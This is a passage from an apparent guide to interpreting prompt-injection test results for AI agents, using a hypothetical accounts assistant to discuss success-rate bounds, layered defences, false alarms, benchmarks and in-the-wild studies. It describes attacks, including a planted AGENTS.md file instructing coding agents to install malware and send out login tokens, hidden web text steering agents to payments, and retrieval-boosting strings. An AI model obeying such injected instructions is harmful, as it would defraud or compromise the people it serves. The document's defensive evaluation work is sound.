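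The ten attempts in each scenario are not independent evidence, for the reason the last table shows, so we can't divide 3 by all 1,290 attempts to get a bound of 0.23%. Anthropic also ran the test with thinking off and again saw no successful attacks, but it used the same 129 scenarios, so this doesn't double the sample.

The 2.3% figure also holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of the ones the buyer cares about. Anthropic curated them, and a confidence interval doesn't cover situations that the sample left out. The attacks came from professional red-teamers. Anthropic says its adaptive attackers refine their attacks by interacting with the model, but it doesn't say whether the red-teamers could also practise against auto mode. The zero would be stronger evidence if they could.

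An attack success rate of zero can also rise when someone repeats the test. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* took its figures from the Opus 4.8 system card of May 2026. With safeguards on, the attack success rate for that model was 0.5% with thinking and zero across all 129 environments without it. In the July card, the same model has one broken scenario in each setting and a rate of 0.08%. The rate without safeguards is 31.5% in both cards, so the safeguards had probably changed in between. Either way, the difference between one broken scenario and none is too small to support any claim about which model is safer. One broken scenario in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Without safeguards, the difference between 81 broken scenarios and 11 is far too large to be chance.

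Percentages can hide how small a test was. VentureBeat reports that after 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in the screen-based test, the breach rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the Opus 5 card has 14 computer-use scenarios. If the Opus 4.6 figures also come from 14 scenarios, the decimals are misleading, since 8 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 82%. For Opus 5, one broken scenario in 14 is compatible with a true rate as high as 34%.

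If the accounts team tries 50 kinds of hostile invoice in its own tests and none succeeds, it can claim an attack success rate below about 6%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 scenarios without a single success. Most companies will never write that many, and setting a limit on payments is less work.

### Whether two layers fail together

Vendors often argue that an attack has to get past several layers. With two layers, the combined miss rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate *on the attacks that got past the first*, not on all attacks. Suppose the accounts assistant has an email filter and a check on outgoing actions, and each misses 5% of all attacks. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If the check misses the same attacks as the filter, the two together still miss 5%, so the check adds nothing.

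Anthropic says in its card that auto mode's probes act on incoming data and its classifier on outgoing actions, "so that the two layers fail independently".

The probes and the classifier work at different points, which is a reason to expect some independence between them. If an email contains encoded instructions that the probes can't read, the agent may still make a strange tool call, which the classifier has a chance to catch. But an attack can look ordinary at both points. A forged notice that a supplier has changed banks looks like normal correspondence, and the payment that follows looks like a normal payment.

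The browser results don't show whether the defence layers fail independently. About 406 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. Two independent layers that each miss 5% of attacks would let through about one in 400, but so would one layer that misses 0.25% combined with another that stops nothing. The result of zero successful attacks for Opus 5 is even less informative, because a test of independence needs some attacks that beat both layers.

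It would help to know how many attacks got past each layer and how many got past both. If the probes and the classifier each missed 50 out of 1,000 attacks and failed independently, two or three attacks would be expected to get past both. If 30 did, the layers would largely be failing on the same attacks. Anthropic's card doesn't contain these counts for the browser test.

In the other two tests, the probes ran without the classifier. In coding, they cut the success rate against Opus 5 with thinking from 0.56% to 0.18%, so about a third of the attacks that beat the model also beat the probes. That share was 72% for Opus 4.8 in computer use and 91% for Mythos 5 in coding. These shares are rough, because Anthropic ran each configuration separately. (Against Mythos 5 in coding, the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 with the probes on, presumably by chance.) Even so, a 5% miss rate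 would have been a much too optimistic assumption for this layer, and its usefulness clearly depends on the setting.

The classifier has gaps too, as the 17% miss rate of its earlier version showed.

An attack on auto mode in Claude Code is a partial counterexample to the assumption behind multiplying miss rates, that one layer can't make another worse. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who specialises in prompt injection, hid the harmful step inside what looks like routine work with files (Willison, 2026). He claims that the attack works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode even blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.

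The 80% is Rehberger's own figure for one attack in a coding product rather than the browser, so it doesn't contradict the zero in 129. But it makes it hard to accept that the two layers fail independently in general. A buyer should assume that some attacks will get past both layers, and ask what would limit the damage when they do.

### How often an alarm is right

Besides missing attacks, a filter can mistake clean text for an attack. Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms, because almost all the text an agent reads is clean.

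In a hypothetical example, a filter catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean items, and one item in 10,000 contains an injection. A million items then include 100 injections, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean items. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 1%.

If the accounts mailbox receives 200 items a day, the filter raises about two false alarms a day, while a real injection arrives once every 50 days. The reviewer will therefore see about a hundred false alarms for each real one. After a few weeks, people will probably stop reading the alarms carefully, much as the paid testers did with Claude Code's approval prompts. If the filter instead blocks whatever it flags, the company loses about two genuine items a day, some of them invoices.

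The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common injections are.

| Items that contain an injection | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in many test sets | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

A vendor who tests on equal numbers of hostile and clean documents can therefore truthfully report that 99% of the filter's alarms are correct. The buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary business documents, which doesn't depend on the share of hostile documents in the test. If one document in 10,000 is hostile, the filter would have to flag fewer than about one clean document in 10,000 for half its alarms to be correct.

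False alarms accumulate over a task, as attack attempts do. If an agent reads 50 items for one job and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them independently, the job has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice false alarms will cluster, because some filters react to particular words, and a supplier whose invoices use those words will have them flagged every month.

The filter is still useful, because it catches 95 of the 100 injections. But the company should choose a response that causes little disruption even if a hundred false alarms trigger it. For example, it might let the assistant read a flagged invoice with its payment tool switched off.

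Anthropic's injection results for Opus 5 don't include a false-alarm rate for the probes or for auto mode, so a reader can't tell how much ordinary work auto mode blocked to cut the attack success rate from 3.70% to zero in the browser test.

### What developers disclose

For each of its three adaptive tests, Anthropic reports the success rate by attempt and by scenario, with and without safeguards, along with the number of attempts. OpenAI disclosed much less for GPT-5.5, at least in the system card. According to VentureBeat, that card has a single section on prompt injection, covering known (and therefore static) attacks against connectors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also states that, except where noted, its results come from offline evaluations rather than live use.

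OpenAI reports a robustness score, in which higher is better, and this makes differences look smaller than they are. A rise from 98% to 99%, for example, means that half as many attacks succeed. To compare such a score with an attack success rate, readers have to subtract it from 100% and check whether the unit is an attempt or a scenario.

Anthropic's own card has some comparable figures for models from Google and Meta, measured on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan built the benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and two government institutes, using 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the lowest rate for a model from another company. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%.

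Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, since it is publishing its competitors' scores. It tested Claude without additional safeguards but tested the other models through their public services, which may include some, so the comparison is generous to competitors in that respect. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is also unfair to Google, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that contestants attacked when the organisers collected the attacks. Its score therefore isn't directly comparable with the rest.

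The benchmark also tests models rather than products. Google's Chrome agent, for example, has a separate critic that can veto actions, and a score for Gemini alone doesn't measure the critic's effect. A buyer choosing between two vendors' products may get a fair comparison only by testing both with the same attacks, the same number of attempts and each product's normal safeguards.

Anthropic's figures soon go out of date as well. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, simply calls it more resistant. The system card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests. Those requests come from the user, so this is a different weakness from injection, but a buyer who reads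 only that the new model is "safer" won't know which of the two has improved.

In October, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model that a company might choose for a busy mailbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that it largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating a screen. A company that wants Haiku to read invoices should therefore ask for results on tasks where the attack arrives in a document, while one that wants it to click through a supplier's website should look at the screen-based results first.

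## Comparing the test environment with the deployment

Even a result on invoices comes from a test agent reading test invoices. That agent may have had fewer tools and tidier documents than an accounts department would give it, in which case the result overstates how well the defence will work in production. The result could also understate this if the test attackers had far more time and information than any the company will meet. A team can go through such differences one at a time, noting whether each is likely to make the live attack success rate and clean utility higher or lower than the measured values.

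### Two shortcuts that simple tests reward

Many published figures for defences come from AgentDojo, where the average task offers the agent 19.87 tools and takes 3.49 steps. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tasks let a defence score well for the wrong reasons. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to replan partway through. In the other 91, the agent can tell from the request alone which tools to call. To pay a bill in a named file, for example, the agent reads the file and sends the money.

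A defence can work out the tool calls from the user's request and refuse any others, which stops an attacker from adding one. On AgentDojo this barely affects the agent's performance, but in real work the next step often becomes clear only during the task. In one AgentDyn scenario, the bank responds to a transfer of more than $500 by emailing a one-time password. The agent then has to open the inbox, but the defence blocks that call because it wasn't in the original plan.

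Another shortcut is to ignore every instruction found in the data. AgentDojo's files and messages rarely contain harmless instructions, so a filter that flags anything worded as an instruction is nearly always right. Ordinary documents contain many harmless instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, and the filter would wrongly flag these. It also ignores where an instruction appears. Li and colleagues point out that an instruction in a website's official interface deserves more trust than the same text in a user review.

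AgentDyn prevents both shortcuts. It has 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life (email, downloads and bills). Every task requires the agent to replan along the way and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent needs to finish. The average task offers 33.33 tools, takes 7.10 steps and involves 3.17 applications, compared with 1.38 applications in AgentDojo. Pairing the tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases.

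### Ten defences on AgentDyn

For each defence and model, the table lists clean utility and then attack success rate, both as percentages. All the attacks used AgentDojo's standard fixed text. Tool Filter has a model choose at the start which tools a task should need, and hides the rest.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 / 37.8 | 51.7 / 20.6 | 60.0 / 11.9 | 10.0 / 11.9 |
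| Sandwiching | 63.3 / 31.2 | 51.7 / 23.9 | 56.7 / 11.3 | 5.0 / 10.0 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 / 27.6 | 58.3 / 16.9 | 58.3 / 3.8 | 10.0 / 14.9 |
| ProtectAI | 0.0 / 0.9 | 1.7 / 0.7 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.6 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 / 1.7 | 11.7 / 1.8 | 11.7 / 1.3 | 3.3 / 0.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0 / 27.2 | 58.3 / 14.5 | 56.7 / 8.2 | 8.3 / 11.1 |
| Meta-SecAlign | – | – | – | 55.0 / 9.0 |
| Tool Filter | 8.3 / 4.2 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 2.5 |
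| CaMeL | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 / 1.7 | 25.0 / 1.6 | 13.3 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 0.5 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 / 0.8 | 36.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 3.1 | 11.7 / 5.9 |

Most of the low attack success rates come with over-blocking, where the defence stops legitimate work along with the attacks. With ProtectAI, no agent completed more than one task in 60, so its low attack success rate is hardly evidence of security. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tried, because it writes its program before reading anything. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions across many tools, and its mistakes built up over long tasks. GPT-4o with Progent completed none of the shopping tasks, which have 39 tools and take 9.3 steps on average.

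Tests without attacks don't show how much PromptGuard 2 can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. A GPT-4o agent using it completed 60.0% of tasks without an injection but only 20.8% with one, because PromptGuard 2 discards the entire tool output when it detects an injection, including the facts the agent needs. Anyone who can add a sentence to a page can therefore stop such an agent from using the page.

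Meta-SecAlign has the best balance in the table, though its attack success rate was more than four times its 1.9% on AgentDojo. The training also raised clean utility from 10.0% for plain Llama 3.3 to 55.0%, a gain unrelated to stopping attacks.

The averages also hide large differences between types of work, so a vendor could truthfully publish very different figures for the same defence. With GPT-4o-mini, PromptGuard 2 reduced attack success from 41.1% to zero on the GitHub tasks, but only from 80.0% to 79.5% on the daily-life tasks, which are closest to the accounts assistant's.

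Attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent succeeded most often in tasks of around six steps, and not in the longest ones. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 100% for two-step tasks to 23.6% for those of more than ten steps. Perhaps the agent often fails partway through the longest tasks, before it can carry out the attacker's goal.

AgentDyn is better evidence about over-blocking than about security. Li and colleagues chose older models for the main table because newer ones had probably trained on the standard attack. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. Adding DRIFT lowered these rates to 28.3% and 0.2%, so the agent completed less than half as many tasks to prevent attacks that nearly always failed anyway. Adaptive attacks written by hand succeeded only 3.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1, and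 the researchers concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models. Small differences in task completion also mean little, because a single task changes the rate by 1.7 percentage points. But the researchers had no obvious motive to make defences look bad, as some of them also developed PIGuard and DRIFT.

The benchmark probably exaggerates over-blocking for most companies, because all its tasks require new planning while some real work is routine. A team can estimate its mix of routine and open-ended work from a log of requests. That mix can determine which defence is better, as Ma and colleagues' clean utility figures for GPT-4o-mini on the two benchmarks show. Based on those figures, if a fifth of a company's jobs were open-ended, overall clean utility would be about 52% with Progent and 56% with ROPE, compared with 63% for an undefended agent. If half were open-ended, Progent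 would drop to 35% and ROPE to 51%. Progent is ahead on AgentDojo alone, so a buyer who didn't check the request log could choose the wrong product.

### When the agent is certain to see the attack

Some features of tests make agents look less safe than they are. Tests allow many attempts and usually put the injection where the agent is bound to read it, for example in the latest email when the user has asked about that email. A real attacker may first have to get the injected text retrieved. Many agents search a large store of documents by converting the request and every document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The software then passes the model the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

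In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured whether planted text is retrieved. They used 11 standard collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 queries for each. For every query, they added one malicious document and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. Documents containing an ordinary injection never ranked that high.

Chang and colleagues also found a cheap way to get injections retrieved. Without it, most injection benchmarks would greatly overstate the risk to agents that search this way. They put a short string of words in front of the injection to move its embedding closer to the query's. A program finds the string by trying thousands of candidates, keeping the best fifth and drawing new candidates that resemble them. With a string of about ten tokens, the planted document nearly always ranked in the top five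 for most of the collections. Finding the string cost as little as $0.21 per query on OpenAI's embedding model.

The attacker still has to guess what users will ask and which embedding model the system uses. A string built for a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. The study also didn't test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results, and these may be harder to attack.

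Tests usually hand the malicious text directly to the agent instead of making the agent retrieve it. To measure how much this matters, Chang and colleagues ran complete attacks on agents that searched a real collection of emails, using ten common questions and repeating each experiment five times. A team of GPT-4o agents ran the attacker's code 58% of the time when given the text directly. The rate rose to 80% when the agents had to retrieve the text, which had a string and the user's question added in front to make it easier to find. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 54% to 36%. The added words may also make the text look more relevant to the question. A test that hands the text to the agent can therefore understate or overstate the risk.

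This barrier gives the accounts assistant no protection in its inbox, because the assistant's job is to open suppliers' invoices. It might give some protection if the assistant searched years of old correspondence, but only against attackers who hadn't prepared for the barrier.

### Attacks in live use

Unlike testers, who attack because they were asked to, criminals want a return on their effort. Google's security teams looked for signs of such attackers on the public web and published their findings in April 2026. They searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, for known phrases such as "if you are an AI". On its own, the phrase search mostly turned up harmless material, such as articles explaining prompt injection. Gemini then classified the purpose of each suspicious passage, and people reviewed the results.

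Most of the real injections were pranks, requests for better summaries, attempts to get an assistant to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that led agents to a page that never stops loading. The few attempts Google found to steal data were crude. Some sites carried commands to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Attackers were not yet using the more advanced published techniques at scale. However, malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the rise may be from a very small base.

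Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, checking 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl and results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found 31,206 phrase matches and confirmed 15,387 of them as injections, on 11,722 pages. Only 13 were meant to steal data. Thousands were defensive instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal details or copyrighted text, or attempts to expose bots. Website operators had placed 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl, while commenters and other users had placed under 2%.

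About 8 in a million pages in Common Crawl were confirmed to contain injections. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would therefore encounter one of these pages about every four months, and the injection would probably be harmless. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Models obeyed the injections up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the format kept the page's structure. Another difference to check between test and deployment is therefore how the software converts web pages.

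Both studies searched for known phrases, so they would have missed the attacks that most worry an accounts department, such as a forged notice of new bank details, which contains no such phrase. They also didn't cover private email, where an attacker can pick a company whose agent pays bills. The low counts are good evidence that crude injections on the open web are rare and mostly harmless, but they are no evidence about targeted fraud.

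Some reports describe attackers with more to gain. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, a security company, found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a planted AGENTS.md file that the firm Forever Security found in a customer's downloads folder. Coding agents treat files with this name as instructions. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out login tokens. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It couldn't establish how the file got there, but it reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code. These are security vendors' own accounts, and they don't show how often such attacks happen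 or succeed.

Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to cut their costs. A test with skilled attackers may therefore overstate the risk this year but be about right for next year.

### The comparison, line by line

Suppose the company has tested its accounts assistant for two weeks. The testers wrote 60 scenarios, 20 for each of three harms, and an automated attacker made 25 attempts in each scenario. Of the 1,500 attempts, 9 succeeded, in 5 scenarios. The team then compares the test environment with the live system.

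| What to compare | In the test | In live use | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 6 | 11 | ASR probably too low, utility too high |
| Length and openness of tasks | One dictated payment, about 4 steps | A third of requests are "deal with today's emails" | ASR too low, utility too high |
| Harmless instructions in the data | Almost none | At least one in most invoices | Utility too high; ASR too low if staff then loosen the filter |
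| Permissions | A login that can't create payees | A login that can | ASR too low, and the harm could be greater |
| Volume | 1,500 attacks in two weeks | 200 items a day, almost all honest | Number of incidents unknown; approvals probably weaker |
| Software changes after the test | The September version | A newer model and connector | Could be either |
| Attackers' incentives | Testers who knew the filter and were paid to beat it | Mostly nobody, occasionally a fraudster | ASR too high for a casual attacker, perhaps not for a fraudster |
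| Monitoring | Testers checked the bank and outbox after every run | The mail team blocks odd senders, but nobody reads the outbox | ASR too high for repeated attempts; successes stay hidden for longer |

The entry for openness is based on AutoDojo's finding that attacks work better when the user leaves more to the document. The entry for permissions is easy to get wrong, because testers may record that the assistant resisted an attack when it tried to create a payee and failed only because the test login lacked permission. On the live system, the same tool call would go through. Benchmarks can also differ from the deployed product. AgentDyn's agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. That raises utility, and probably attack success as well, compared with a product that asks.

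To turn a success rate into a number of incidents, the team has to guess how many attacks will arrive. If one item in 10,000 is hostile, the assistant receives about five attacks a year. At the test's rate of 0.6% per attempt, one would succeed roughly every 33 years. For suppliers who have practised elsewhere, the scenario-level rate of 5 in 60 is a better guide. It gives a success about every two and a half years, so the choice of rate matters more here than its precision.

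After a software change, the team can't know which way the old result is wrong until it tests again. Sometimes it can't tell that the software has changed. Ox Security, a vendor that analysed open-source components between July and October 2026, reports that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers control, so customers couldn't check which code was running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* doesn't make clear whether the 67% refers to all the servers or only the suspicious ones. The article also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox Security saw. Comparing those servers with the version the team tested would reveal nothing.

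The testers counted every successful attack because they were looking for them. In live use, the company might not learn that the assistant has sent a phishing message to another supplier until that supplier complains, so a quarter without reported incidents doesn't confirm the test results.

The team shouldn't count the entries marked "too low" and "too high" and assume that they cancel, because it doesn't know how large any of the effects are. It should instead remove the differences that are easy to remove. In a day or two, the team can connect the test copy to a test bank and give it all 11 tools and the same permissions as the live system. The harmless instructions can come from last year's real invoices, with the account numbers changed. The team will still have to use judgement about attackers' incentives.

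### Wording the result

In the test of the accounts assistant, 9 of 1,500 prompt injection attempts succeeded. The manager who commissioned the test would like to write that "the accounts assistant blocks 99.4% of prompt injection attacks". The percentage is correct, but the sentence claims more than the test showed. Nobody tested attacks through images or ledger comments, among others, and the result doesn't guarantee that the assistant will block future attacks. The sentence also leaves unclear that the percentage is a share of attempts, and that it counts a payment to a stranger the same as a phishing email.

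Researchers also make claims that go beyond their results. The abstract of Chang and colleagues' paper reports "over 80% success" for stealing login keys, but the results show 80%, and only for a team of GPT-4o agents. A single GPT-4o agent executed the attacker's code in 2% to 4% of runs. The paper's limitations section is much better, because it restricts the findings to retrieval by embeddings and names the kinds of system that the study left out. Similarly, AgentDyn's abstract concludes that existing defences are "still far from real-world deployment". Its experiments show only that, on 60 tasks that all required new planning, most of the ten defences either let many attacks through or blocked most of the work.

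A careful version for the accounts assistant might read as follows.

> In September 2026, two testers and an automated attacker made 1,500 attempts, in 60 scenarios, to misuse version 4.2 of the accounts assistant through the text of supplier emails and PDF invoices. They knew which filter was running. No attempt led to a payment into an account outside the ledger in any of 20 scenarios. In 1 of 20 scenarios the assistant sent ledger data to a supplier who should not have had it, and in 4 of 20 it sent a phishing message to another supplier. It completed 46 of 50 ordinary requests with the same settings, and 48 with the added defences off. The test copy had 6 of the 11 live tools and a login that could not create payees. The testers did not try scanned invoices, ledger comments or attacks spread over several sessions. The results apply only until the model, the filter, a connector or the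 list of tools changes.

The statement gives a unit for each number and a separate result for each harm. Its last sentence uses the same events that trigger a review of the boundary record. If the live system already has a newer model and connector, as in the table, the statement describes an old version, and the team should say so or test again.

The zero for payments comes from 20 scenarios, and on its own is compatible with a true rate of about 14%. But the payment service refuses any account that isn't in the ledger, and the team has checked this directly by sending it faulty calls. The claim should therefore be that the assistant can't pay an account outside the ledger as long as neither it nor an attacker can change the ledger. This doesn't cover an inflated bill from a supplier already in the ledger.

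A finance director may read only one line, but that line can still be honest: "In a two-week test of an earlier version, attackers got the assistant to misuse its email in 5 of 40 scenarios." She might reasonably ask why the assistant can still send email without anyone checking.
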